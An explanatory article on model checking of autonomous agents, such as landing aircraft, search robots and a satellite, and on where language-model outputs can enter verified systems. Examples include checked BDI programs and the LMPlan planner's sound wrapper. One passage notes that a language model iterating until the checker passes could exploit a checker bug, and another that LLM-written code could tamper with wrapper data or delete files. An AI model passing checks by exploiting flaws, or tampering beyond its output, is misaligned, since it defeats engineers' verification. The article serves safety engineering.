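# Design-time and runtime use of language models in formally verified agents

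## What model checking establishes, and when a language model can be used

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether every possible behaviour of a formal model meets a stated requirement. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, traces it to the early 1980s, when researchers in the United States and France proposed it independently. Engineers use it on circuits, communication protocols and device drivers, and researchers have extended it to the programs that make decisions for robots, satellites and aircraft. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can enter such a program at two quite different points.

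*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes an uncrewed aircraft that must make an emergency landing at one of up to four sites: an empty field, an empty public road, a field with overhead power lines and a field with people in it. The aircraft chooses using a fixed ranking in which harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. Dennis and Fisher checked its choice for every combination of available sites (fifteen, if at least one must be open) and confirmed, for example, that it lands on the road only when no empty field is available. The example goes back to *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016). In that system, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a separate planner proposes the candidate plans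 and annotates each with the principles it would violate. The model checker covers the agent that picks among them.

That work did not use a language model, but one could be used at design time or at runtime. In design-time use, a language model writes an artifact (a plan, a program, a formal model or a specification), which people or tools check and then freeze before the agent goes into service. For example, before the first flight, an engineer could ask a language model to write the landing plans, run the model checker on them, repair whatever fails and freeze the result. In runtime use, the deployed agent calls the language model while operating, and the answers affect what the agent does. For example, the aircraft could send a language model a description of the engine failure and the sites in range, then fly to the site given in the answer.

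A guarantee from model checking generally still holds when a language model is used at design time, because the model checker takes the plans as input regardless of who or what wrote them. A guarantee may also hold when a language model is used at runtime, but explaining why requires some definitions.

### States, traces and properties

A model checker works on a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, a relation that fixes which states may follow which, and labels that list the facts true in each state. One state of the aircraft might carry the labels "engine failed" and "empty field available", with a transition to a state labelled "descending to empty field". A trace is one complete path through the system, such as cruising, engine failed, descending to empty field, landed. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats every trace as infinite,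 repeating the final state forever if the program stops, so that the same definitions cover programs that stop and programs that don't. It defines a property as a set of traces, and a program has the property if all of its traces belong to the set.

Engineers describe sets of infinite sequences in temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. G p means that p holds now and in every later state, F p that p holds at some point, X p that p holds in the next state, and p U q that q eventually holds and p holds until then. The rule about the road becomes G(choose road → no empty field available). Some temporal logics also distinguish what is inevitable from what is possible. In the notation of Emerson and colleagues, AF landed means that the aircraft lands in every possible future, and EF landed means that it lands in at least one.

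Two kinds of property matter throughout. A safety property rules something out: the aircraft never chooses the field with people while another site is open. A progress property, which most of the literature calls a liveness property, requires something to happen eventually: after an engine failure, the aircraft lands. Alpern and Schneider made the distinction exact. Write σ for a trace, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite beginning and β for any infinite continuation. Then

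- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β;
- P is a progress property if, for every α, there is some β such that αβ is in P.

So a violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing afterwards can repair it. A progress property can still be satisfied after any finite beginning, because the required event could still happen. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a progress property. For example, "hold altitude until over the field" combines "never leave that altitude before reaching the field" with "eventually reach the field".

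A monitor is a program that inspects each proposed action at runtime and blocks those that would break a specification. It can check only the finite part of a run that has occurred so far, along with the proposed next step. This is enough to catch a step that would violate a safety property, but not to establish that an aircraft still circling has violated "eventually lands". Adding a deadline turns that requirement into a safety property, which the monitor can check.

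A model checker does not have to wait, because its input is the whole transition system. For the simplest kind of safety property, it collects every state reachable from the start and checks whether any of them is bad. A path to a bad state is a counterexample. For AF p, it works backwards. It starts with the states where p holds, adds every state whose successors are all in the set, and repeats until there are no more states to add. If the starting state is in the final set, p is inevitable. The procedure always terminates if the number of states is finite.

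Model checking gets harder as systems grow, because a system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ combined states. This growth is called state explosion. In the same lecture, Emerson says that listing states one by one is comfortable up to around a million states. Larger systems need compressed representations or a simplified model, and the meaning of a result from a simplified model depends on what the model leaves out.

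### The form of a guarantee

Write A for the agent's program, E for the environment model (the formal description of what the world may do or report to the agent) and P for the specification (the formal statement of what the agent must or must not do). A successful check establishes

A ∥ E ⊨ P

where ∥ stands for running the two together and ⊨ for "satisfies". Every trace that A and E can jointly produce has property P. The letters vary. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes E, M ⊨ P, and Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe a procedure with a system, an environment and a property as its inputs, and a yes or a no as its output. A no usually comes with a counterexample trace, which tells the engineer where to look.

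Unlike testing, a proof by model checking covers every behaviour that A ∥ E contains, though none outside it. An agent that reads one yes-or-no sensor twenty times faces more than a million possible sequences of readings, and a thousand test flights sample at most a thousand of them. Wing points out that trying behaviours one by one can never be complete when the state space is very large or infinite.

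The form of A depends on the agent. Several of the cases below concern BDI agents, which are programs built from explicit beliefs (stored statements about the world), desires (goals) and intentions (plans the agent has committed to). The agent selects plans from a library, and each plan has a trigger, a condition and a body of actions. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) gives a small example of a robot searching rubble for survivors on a three-by-three grid. The goal of leaving the area triggers one of its plans, whose condition is that the robot believes a human is in its current square. The body of that plan records that the robot has found someone. Other plans send the robot to a square it has not yet checked.

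The environment model for this robot is deliberately crude. Whenever the program requests sensor readings, the model returns either "human" or "no human", and the checker explores both cases. Using this model, Dennis and colleagues proved the safety property that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. They also proved the progress property that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited all nine squares.

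Both results concern the robot's beliefs, so a robot with a broken camera could satisfy them and still leave a survivor behind. To prove that the robot actually finds the human, Dennis and colleagues had to assume that the sensors are accurate, the motors work and the human stays in one place. The proof fails if the human may wander. They acknowledge that their guarantees cover the system's decisions and leave its external effects to separate analysis.

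An environment model like this one over-approximates the real world, allowing behaviour that would never occur. If P holds on all the traces of such an E, it holds on the real ones, provided E includes them. But over-approximation also causes false alarms, especially for progress properties. A second robot in the same study clears rubble until its sensors report that the human is free to lift. Dennis and colleagues could not prove that the robot ever believes the human is free, because E allows sensors that never report clear ground. They could prove that it eventually forms the intention to free the human, or already believes the human is free. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list the variables E would need, and expect an over-approximate E to produce so many spurious counterexamples that the check is useless.

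The specification P can also be wrong. Dennis and Fisher programmed a smart home to follow the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology that forbids, among other things, using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. They gave "lights on" a value of −1 for the electricity and "people are safe" a value of +10. When a fire broke out in the dark, people needed light to find their way out. The home did not evacuate them, because turning on the lights counted as a bad consequence used to achieve a good one. A check that the home obeyed the doctrine could have passed. The fault appears when checking the simpler requirement that the home always chooses to evacuate in a fire, which Dennis and Fisher also tried to verify. Checking A against one P cannot show that a different P was needed, and this is equally true when a language model writes P.

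### What a call to a language model returns

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Surrounding software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again until the answer ends. The model thus defines a probability distribution over whole answers, in which the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. If the software draws tokens at random according to these probabilities, the same emergency can produce "road" on one occasion and "field" on another. If it always picks the most probable token, the answer stays the same as long as the prompt, the model, and the hardware and software running it do not change.

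Repeatability turns the language model into a fixed function, but a model checker still needs that function's output for every prompt the aircraft could send, and even a slightly different wind reading makes a different prompt. A checker also can't enumerate every possible answer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, puts a typical vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁵⁰ different ten-token answers. If the program around the language model accepts only the names of the four landing sites and rejects everything else, a checker can try all four, regardless of how likely the model is to give each one.

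### Three questions inside "design time or runtime"

That last possibility complicates the distinction between design-time and runtime use, which combines three questions: when the program calls the language model, when something checks the output, and whether the output can still change after the check. One answer usually implies the other two, but not always. Here are five ways to use a language model for the aircraft.

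| Arrangement | When the call happens | When the check happens | Can the output change afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes landing plans; engineers check and freeze them | Before deployment | Before deployment | No |
| As above, but operators later edit the plans without a new check | Before deployment | Before deployment | Yes |
| The model writes a whole plan after the engine fails; a checker examines it before the descent | In flight | In flight, before the plan starts | No |
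| The model picks one action at a time; a monitor inspects each | In flight | In flight, before each action | No, but the next action is a new output |
| The model picks one action at a time; investigators read the log | In flight | After landing | No, but the aircraft has already acted |

The second and third arrangements are harder to classify. In the second, the language model never runs in flight, but the guarantee covers a plan library that the aircraft no longer has. This is not design-time use by the definition above, because the library was not kept fixed. In the third, the language model is called at runtime, but the aircraft executes no step of the plan until the whole plan has been checked. There is no assurance before take-off that the language model will produce an acceptable plan in time. A safety property can still hold if the aircraft has a safe fallback, but it is harder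 to guarantee that the aircraft eventually lands.

Published classifications tend to address one of the questions and leave the others implicit. Dantas and colleagues sort their 38 studies by when the check happens. They count 15 before execution, 8 during it and 6 afterwards, and the remaining 9 have no defined time. Their "before execution" category can include both a workflow that engineers check once before deployment and a plan that a language model has just written for the current task.

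Whether the output can still change gets the least attention, perhaps because the design of older systems already settled it. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a BDI agent for a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. The agent chooses among plans that people wrote in advance for that mission, and the model checker works offline on the same code that the rover will run. They add that their method of explaining the rover's decisions should also work for a system that learns new plans, as long as the explaining component has access to the plan store. The model-checking result, however, holds only for the plan library the checker explored, so a new plan requires either a new check or an argument that the old check already covered it.

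The following cases vary these three answers one at a time. The first is an agent program that engineers check before deployment and do not change afterwards.

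## An agent program checked before deployment: Gwendolen and its model checker

Gwendolen is a programming language for BDI agents, and Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a model checker that runs Gwendolen programs without first translating them into a separate model. The checks on the search robot and the landing aircraft described above both used AJPF. People wrote all of those programs, but they are a good baseline for asking what would change if a language model had written them, because engineers finish each program before deployment and AJPF checks the code that will run. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends designing robots so that a symbolic agent makes the high-level decisions and a tool can verify its choices.

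### A landing rule with eight cases

Take an aircraft with two possible landing sites, a field and a road. The road is always available. The agent can hold three beliefs: that it can reach the field, that there are people in the field, and that there are people on the road. An engineer asks a language model for a landing rule and gets "if the field is reachable, land there, otherwise use the road". In slightly simplified Gwendolen, this is two plans:

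```
+!land : { B field_reachable } ← land_field;
+!land : { ⊤ }                 ← land_road;
```

The part before the colon is the trigger, and `+!land` means the agent has just acquired the goal of landing. The braces hold the condition, where B stands for "the agent believes" and ⊤ is always true. The body follows the arrow, and here it is a single command to the flight controls. Both plans apply when the field is reachable. Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues point out in *CAN-verify* that Gwendolen takes the first applicable plan, so it uses the second only when the first does not apply.

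The engineer wants the aircraft never to land where it believes there are people if it believes that another available site is empty. AJPF's property language can express this because it has operators for what the agent believes (B), what its goals are (G), what it intends (I) and which action it took last (A). Since G is taken, "always" becomes □. The requirement has two parts:

- □(A land_field ∧ B people_in_field → B people_on_road)
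- □(A land_road ∧ B people_on_road → ¬B field_reachable ∨ B people_in_field)

The first part allows the aircraft to land among people in the field only if there are people on the road too. The second allows it to land among people on the road only if the field is out of reach or also has people in it.

The software that checks this has several layers, which Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, describe. The Gwendolen interpreter is a Java program. It runs on Java PathFinder, a special Java virtual machine that can save the state of a running program and return to it later. AJPF extends Java PathFinder with the property language. A check of the landing rule goes like this:

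1. The interpreter starts the agent with the goal of landing.
2. The agent asks for its sensor readings. A small environment program, also in Java, answers by making a random choice for each of the three beliefs. Java PathFinder intercepts the random choice, saves the state and continues with one of the possible outcomes.
3. The interpreter goes through the plans in order, tests each condition against the agent's beliefs and runs the body of the first plan that applies.
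4. At points that the interpreter's designers have chosen, it notifies AJPF that the agent has reached a new state. AJPF then works out which parts of the property are true. To decide whether the agent believes there are people in the field, it uses the same procedure that the interpreter uses to test plan conditions.
5. AJPF passes these results to an automaton built from the negation of the property, which accepts exactly the runs that violate it. If the automaton accepts a run, that run is a counterexample.
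6. Otherwise Java PathFinder goes back to the last saved state and tries the next outcome, until there are none left.

In this example the environment program chooses the beliefs once and holds them until the aircraft has landed, so there are 2³ = 8 cases.

| Field reachable | People in field | People on road | First program lands in | Repaired program lands in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | field | field |
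| yes | no | yes | field | field |
| yes | yes | no | field (violation) | road |
| yes | yes | yes | field | field |
| no | no | no | road | road |
| no | no | yes | road | road |
| no | yes | no | road | road |
| no | yes | yes | road | road |

The first program fails in one case, where the field is reachable but has people in it and the road is empty. The engineer can repair the program by hand or send the counterexample back to the language model. The repair is to use the field only if it is empty or the road is occupied:

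```
+!land : { B field_reachable, ~B people_in_field } ← land_field;
+!land : { B field_reachable, B people_on_road }   ← land_field;
+!land : { ⊤ }                                     ← land_road;
```

All eight cases now pass. In three of them the aircraft still lands among people, which the property permits because no available site is empty.

`~B` means that the agent does not hold the belief, which is different from believing the opposite. If the camera fails, the agent has no belief about people in the field, and the program treats the field as empty. Checking the eight cases can't reveal this problem, because they use one value for both "the camera saw nobody" and "the camera failed". An environment model with three values for each site (occupied, empty, unknown) would have 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 cases, and the engineer would have to decide what the aircraft should do in the new ones.

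### A satellite with a broken thruster

The study that introduced the search robot also includes a check of a program from a real engineering project, which controls a satellite that must take up a position in a formation in low Earth orbit. The satellite has thrusters on the x, y and z axes, each with two fuel lines, and the program switches lines if one ruptures. The program's developers did not write it with verification in mind. They had tested it in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent introduced hardware failures, and on physical mock-ups that they could push off course by hand.

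To build the environment model, Dennis and colleagues read the code of the component that turns sensor data into beliefs, and listed every belief it could produce. Most had a few possible values, such as the name of a thruster or a position. The name of a flight plan was harder to list because a numerical component generates it on request. But the agent passes the name to the controls without examining it, so one placeholder could stand for every name. They also assumed that reasoning takes no time, so new information arrives only when the agent acts.

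The properties include assumptions about the hardware. One is that if the agent asks for a flight plan, it eventually believes it has one. Another is that if it executes the plan, it eventually believes it is in position. A property then has the form "if these assumptions hold, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position", so readers can see which assumptions the result depends on.

| Failures in the environment model | Result, given that flight plans arrive and work | States | Time |
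|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| Thrusters x, y and z can break | It eventually believes this, or it believes a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Only thruster x can break, and switching fuel lines repairs it | It eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |

The second result is weak, since the agent could satisfy it by noticing a broken thruster and doing nothing. The third is stronger but covers only one thruster. Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove it for all three, but the extra assumptions made the automaton too large to build in a reasonable time.

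These checks ran on a laptop from about 2013, but they were still slow for so few states. The second check covered about 3.5 states per second. At that rate, the million states that Emerson called comfortable would take more than three days. Much of the time goes to running the actual program, since AJPF has to execute the interpreter, including any logical deductions the agent makes, to find the next state. Other checkers for BDI agents also hit state explosion. When Xu and colleagues checked a robot that patrols a building, the time to construct the model grew exponentially, from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours, as they increased the number of floors towards 20. They consider this acceptable for a tool that engineers use at design time.

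The satellite check found errors that the testing had missed. In one, the agent had already aborted a manoeuvre when it learned that another thruster had broken. In another, a thruster the agent had repaired reported a fault again. The program had no suitable plans for these cases, so the developers added some. Such sequences depend on information changing at an awkward moment. Testers have to think of them in advance, while AJPF reaches them by trying every combination.

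### Choosing the least bad plan

The 2016 work on ethical choices, which introduced the four-site landing scenario, grew out of a 2013 prototype called Ethan. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built Ethan by changing how Gwendolen selects plans. They assume that the agent's ordinary plans are ethical and follow the rules of the air. If no ordinary plan applies, or the agent has tried them all, it turns to the separate planner that proposes and labels new ones. The ethical concerns on the labels are ranked by seriousness, and the agent prefers the plan whose worst violation is less serious. If the worst violations are equally serious, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at the most serious rank where the two plans differ.

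In one scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules of the air require a right turn, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner offers three new plans:

- turn left, which breaks the right-turn rule (rank 2);
- return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4);
- make an emergency landing, which breaks a low-flying rule (rank 2) and risks hitting objects on the ground (rank 3) or an aircraft (rank 4).

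The agent turns left and, when the other aircraft matches the turn, returns to base. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to explore every pattern in which these plans could succeed or fail. For each of the four concerns, they proved that if the chosen plan violates it, then every plan the agent has not yet tried violates something at least as serious. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

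These four properties are slightly weaker than the claim that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan. In another of their scenarios, an aircraft low on fuel can land on an empty road, violating concerns of rank 4 and 2, in a field with power lines, violating concerns of rank 4, 3, 2 and 1, or in a field with people in it, violating a concern of rank 5. The agent correctly chooses the road. But an agent that chose the power lines would also satisfy properties of this form, because the other two options each violate a concern of rank 4 or above. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of a similar kind can establish the stronger claim. In the 2016 paper, they do make that claim, but qualify it by saying that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

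The result also depends on what AJPF varies. Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* lists three approaches for the aircraft. One keeps the plans and their consequences fixed and varies which plans are available, as in the check on the four landing sites. Another varies whether each plan succeeds, as in the head-on scenario. The third uses anonymous plans and tries every combination of concerns that they might violate. Dennis and Fisher describe a similar check on a robot that uses Asimov's laws of robotics to choose how to keep a person away from danger. For each law and each pair of possible tasks, the environment program can return that the first task is better, the second is better, or the two are equal, and AJPF tries all three.

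Checks with anonymous plans apply to plans that nobody has written yet, as long as their labels come from the same list, but they do not catch wrong labels. If the planner labels a landing among people as harmless, the agent will choose it without violating any property that AJPF proved.

### From beliefs to the world

A cruise-control agent in the satellite study shows how engineers can connect a proof about an agent's beliefs to the physical world. Loos and colleagues had already used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, to prove that cars avoid collisions if they accelerate only when a formula says the gap ahead is safe. Dennis and colleagues then wrote a Gwendolen agent that also has the goal of driving at the speed limit, and a second version that adds the British rules on overtaking. They used AJPF to prove that the agent accelerates only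 when it believes the gap is safe.

To conclude that the car does not collide, three things have to be true:

- the agent accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe, which AJPF proved;
- whenever the agent believes this, the gap really is safe according to the formula;
- a car that follows the formula does not collide, which Loos and colleagues proved for their model of the cars' motion.

The middle step is an assumption about sensors and arithmetic, which checking the agent cannot establish. Engineers have to support it by other means, such as measuring how often the sensor is wrong. Dennis and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of evidence into a probabilistic result. For example, if sensors and actions each work 98% of the time, an engineer might show that in 97% of cases the agent never believes it is in a bad state. In 2013 they had only begun to investigate this approach.

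The landing program needs the same step. If people are standing under trees where the camera can't see them, the agent believes the field is empty and lands there, and the property still holds. Having a language model write the program instead of a person doesn't change this risk, because the error comes from the camera failing to detect people on the field.

### Why the result does not depend on the author

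Suppose that AJPF finds no violation in the repaired landing program. Using A for the program, E for the environment model and P for the property, the argument that the deployed aircraft satisfies P goes as follows:

1. AJPF has explored A with E and reported that P holds.
2. AJPF is sound, meaning that it reports this only when it is true. So A ∥ E ⊨ P.
3. E includes every sequence of beliefs that the aircraft's sensors can produce.
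4. The aircraft runs A.
5. So the aircraft satisfies P.

AJPF performs the same computation on A and returns the same answer whether a programmer or a language model wrote it. The author affects how many drafts fail before one passes, and therefore how much checking is needed, but failed drafts never reach the aircraft.

This reasoning is much older than language models. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) applied it to compilers, which translate source code into code a machine can run. Proving that a compiler always translates correctly is difficult, and the proof may need redoing whenever the compiler changes. The paper proposed checking each translation after it is produced, so that nobody has to trust the compiler. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) considered a computer that receives a program from an untrusted source. The sender attaches a formal proof that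 the program obeys the receiver's safety policy, and the receiver checks the proof before running the program. Checking the proof is simple even though finding it may be hard, and the receiver needs to know nothing about the sender.

DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities accept for airborne software, contains a version of the same idea. It requires engineers to qualify a tool (show that it is reliable enough for its purpose) if the tool replaces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. A code generator therefore needs no qualification if engineers put its output through the verification that the standard demands. That verification includes reviews and tests, so one successful model-checking run would not be enough. A model checker also needs qualification if engineers rely on it in place of a review and nobody repeats its work.

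The argument therefore moves the burden of trust from the author to steps 2, 3 and 4.

Soundness is a stronger assumption for AJPF than for Necula's proof checker, which can be a small program. AJPF relies on Java PathFinder, the toolkit behind the interpreter and the automaton construction, and a bug in any of these could hide a violation. An ordinary programmer would hit such a bug only by accident. A language model that revises its program until AJPF accepts it is more likely to end up with one that passes because of the bug, since the revision stops once a program passes, whether or not the program is correct.

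The environment model has to include everything the sensors can report at each moment. The landing example holds the beliefs fixed until the aircraft is on the ground. If people can walk into the field during the descent, E omits some sequences that can really occur, and checking the eight cases does not cover them. The satellite study's assumption that nothing changes while the agent reasons carries the same risk, though the risk is smaller if the agent reasons quickly.

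The final condition is that the aircraft runs exactly what AJPF checked. AJPF has an advantage here over tools that need a hand-made model of the program, because it has no translation step that could make the model differ from the program. Luckcuck and colleagues note, however, that the agent executes as bytecode on a Java virtual machine, while the guarantee concerns its source code. The deployed aircraft would also normally use an ordinary Java virtual machine instead of Java PathFinder, so the two have to behave alike.

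The result of the check also depends on the interpreter. Xu and colleagues note that BDI language definitions usually let an agent choose any applicable plan, whereas Gwendolen takes the first. Under the more permissive rule, the repaired landing program fails again. If the field is reachable and empty and there are people on the road, the last plan also applies, and the agent may land on the road. To be safe under both rules, the last plan needs an explicit condition that either the field is out of reach, or it is occupied and the road is empty. An AJPF result therefore applies to a program together with its interpreter, and an engineer who replaces the interpreter, edits the program or lets the agent add plans after the check has to run it again.

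The paper on Ethan accidentally shows how a program can differ from its description. In one scenario, an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards an aircraft with people on board. The text ranks damage to the drone as least serious (1) and a collision with the other aircraft as most serious (4), but the printed program reverses these numbers. Under the paper's rule for comparing plans, an agent with the printed ranks would continue straight into the other aircraft. This is probably a slip in the listing, since the paper reports that the agent turned left. But a person who reviewed only the description would have approved the wrong program, and checking the printed code against a property such as "never choose the other aircraft if the runway lights are an option" would have caught the error.

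The author can matter in one more way, even when all of these conditions hold. In translation validation, the source program specifies everything the translation should do. P usually specifies much less, and it may itself be wrong. A program that responds to `+!land` by waiting forever satisfies the landing property in all eight cases, because the aircraft never lands and so never lands among people. Adding a progress property, that the aircraft eventually lands somewhere, rules this program out, but other bad programs are harder to anticipate. A human programmer asked for a landing rule would not normally include a plan that dumps fuel over a town on the way down, so nobody thinks to write a property against it. A pass means the same thing for either author, but an engineer who can't rely on the author's common sense has to specify more in P.

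## A planning program written once per domain: LMPlan

AJPF checks every run of one program against one environment model. This is harder for a planning program, which has to work on problems of any size, each with its own objects and state space. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) leave the program unverified but ensure that every plan it produces is valid. Their planner, LMPlan, uses a language model to write a Python program once for each family of problems, then solves them without calling the model again.

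### Actions in PDDL

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard format for planning problems. A domain file defines the types of object, the facts that can hold and the available actions. A problem file lists particular objects, a starting state and a goal. A delivery domain might include this action, adapted from an example by Chen and colleagues:

```
(:action load
  :parameters   (?p - package ?t - truck ?c - city)
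  :precondition (and (at ?p ?c) (at ?t ?c)
                     (>= (space ?t) (weight ?p)))
  :effect       (and (in ?p ?t) (not (at ?p ?c))
                     (decrease (space ?t) (weight ?p))))
```

Names with a question mark are variables. The precondition requires the package and the truck to be in the same city, and the truck to have enough space. The effect puts the package in the truck, removes it from the city and reduces the truck's remaining space. An action is applicable in a state if its precondition holds there. A plan is valid if each action is applicable when executed and the final state satisfies the goal.

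### From the prompt to a plan

LMPlan uses a language model to write a policy, a function that takes a state and returns an action. The prompt contains instructions, the domain file, two small problems from the domain, and a worked example from an unrelated domain in which a robot carries balls between two rooms. Chen and colleagues called three language models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash) ten times each per domain. They ran the resulting policies on ten small problems and kept the one with the best score, which rewarded solving problems quickly.

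Ordinary code, which the language model did not write, surrounds the chosen policy. To solve a new problem, this wrapper does the following:

1. It computes the list of applicable actions in the current state, using a database query.
2. It passes the state and the list to the policy, which returns an action.
3. If the action is not on the list, the wrapper picks a random one that is.
4. It applies the action to the state, following the effects in the domain file. Nothing happens in the real world.
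5. It repeats these steps until the goal holds, and then returns the sequence of actions as the plan. If it reaches a state with no applicable actions, it returns no plan.

Suppose a truck has 5 units of capacity, and packages weighing 3 and 4 are waiting in the same city. The policy loads the first package, which leaves 2 units. If a bug then makes the policy try to load the second, that action is not on the list, so the wrapper substitutes another, such as driving away.

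Chen and colleagues prove that this procedure is sound, meaning that any plan it returns is valid. Write s₀ for the starting state, App(s) for the actions applicable in s, f(s, a) for the state that results from doing a in s, and π for the policy. At each step

- aᵢ = π(sᵢ) if π(sᵢ) is in App(sᵢ), and otherwise a random member of App(sᵢ);
- sᵢ₊₁ = f(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Every aᵢ belongs to App(sᵢ), so the whole sequence can be carried out from s₀. The wrapper returns a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ only if sₙ satisfies the goal, so any plan it returns is valid.

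The theorem does not guarantee that the procedure ever returns a plan. A policy could drive the truck back and forth forever. In the terms defined earlier, the wrapper guarantees safety (never returning an invalid plan) but not progress (eventually returning a plan).

### Adding search

To extend the guarantee to finding a plan, Chen and colleagues also had the language models write value functions, which estimate how far a state is from the goal. Greedy best-first search, a standard algorithm, keeps a queue of states it has reached. It repeatedly removes the state with the lowest estimate and adds that state's unseen successors to the queue, until it finds a goal state.

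This search is sound for the same reason as before. It is also complete if the number of states is finite. Given enough time and memory, it eventually gets to every reachable state, so it finds a plan whenever one exists. A value function can return infinity to indicate that the goal is out of reach, and if it is wrong, the search may discard the only route to the goal. The wrapper therefore replaces infinity with a large number, so that a bad estimate can delay a state but not remove it. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman, 2025) uses a similar division of labour, but its language model writes a value function for each problem instead of each domain.

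A third version combines the two programs. It alternates between the ordinary queue and a second queue of states the policy would move to. A useless policy wastes some search effort, but the search remains complete for finite state spaces.

### Problems solved

Chen and colleagues tested LMPlan on ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 90 problems in each. The largest problems had up to a hundred times as many objects as the small ones used to select the programs. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem. The comparison included LAMA, a strong general-purpose planner; WLGOOSE, which learns value functions with older machine-learning methods; and a search guided by FF, a widely used hand-designed estimate. All the methods in the table are sound.

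| Method | Complete? | Blocksworld | Rovers | Sokoban | All ten domains (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMPlan, policy | No | 90 | 12 | 0 | 563 |
| LMPlan, search with value function | Yes | 33 | 32 | 32 | 397 |
| LMPlan, search with both | Yes | 36 | 35 | 34 | 424 |
| LMPlan, policy or search with both, chosen per domain | No | 90 | 35 | 34 | 630 |
| LAMA | Yes | 61 | 67 | 40 | 557 |
| WLGOOSE | Yes | 75 | 37 | 38 | 502 |
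| Search with FF | Yes | 28 | 34 | 36 | 430 |

The policy solved all 90 problems in six domains, but none in Sokoban or in Floortile, a domain about painting floor tiles. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, one bad push can leave a box stuck for good, and a policy that commits to each move cannot go back and try another. The best overall result came from using the small test problems to choose, for each domain, between the policy alone and the combined search.

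Speed mattered more than completeness for the number of problems solved. The search with a value function would eventually solve every solvable problem, but within the limits it solved 166 fewer than the policy. However, in Transport, another delivery domain, some of the policy's plans had up to 100 times the cost of LAMA's.

### What the soundness proof depends on

The proof relies only on the wrapper rejecting inapplicable actions and returning a plan only after reaching the goal, so π need not be a Python program. If LMPlan instead sent the state and the list of applicable actions to a language model at every step and used whatever action came back, every returned plan would still be valid, even if the model gave a different answer each time or no usable answer at all. The same is true of a policy that picks actions at random.

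Experiments that call a language model for each new problem already use this kind of protection. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked models for complete plans and discarded any that failed VAL, a program that checks plans against the PDDL files. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new problems, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner they tested. The plans that passed are as valid as LMPlan's, although the model produced them at runtime.

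Writing a program in advance does not by itself guarantee valid plans. Chen and colleagues point out that Silver and colleagues had earlier used a language model to write programs that output whole plans. An external checker helped correct these programs during development, but nothing guaranteed that their plans for new problems would be valid.

Much of the protection comes from step 4, in which LMPlan tries out the actions in a model before anyone acts on them. In the competition's Spanner domain, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, picking up spanners to tighten the nuts at the gate. Each spanner works only once. He is always allowed to walk past a spanner, but if he reaches the gate with too few, he can't go back for more. In LMPlan this happens only in the simulation, and the wrapper returns no plan. An agent that carried out each action as soon as the policy chose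 it could get stuck at the gate even if every action was applicable. Blocking forbidden actions in the real world, as Soteria does in a later case, does not prevent this.

The proof also assumes that the domain file is correct. If the file's author forgot the condition about space in the truck, a plan that overloads the truck counts as valid, so it matters who writes and checks these files.

The proof also assumes that π only returns an action, but Python code can also change the wrapper's data or delete files. An engineer who wants the theorem to hold for untrusted code has to isolate that code from the wrapper. A language model called at every step could be easier to contain, since the wrapper could treat its answer as plain text and look for it in the list of applicable actions.

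### What writing the program once provides

If soundness comes from the wrapper, the case for design-time use has to rest on other advantages, most obviously cost. Chen and colleagues paid about $0.0066 per DeepSeek-R1 query on average, so ten candidate policies for a domain cost less than seven cents, and running the chosen one required no more queries. At the same price per query, calling the model at every step of a single 200-step plan would cost about $1.31. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to improve planning programs over many rounds, which cost more in development but still averaged only $1.82 per domain. The resulting programs took about half a second per problem.

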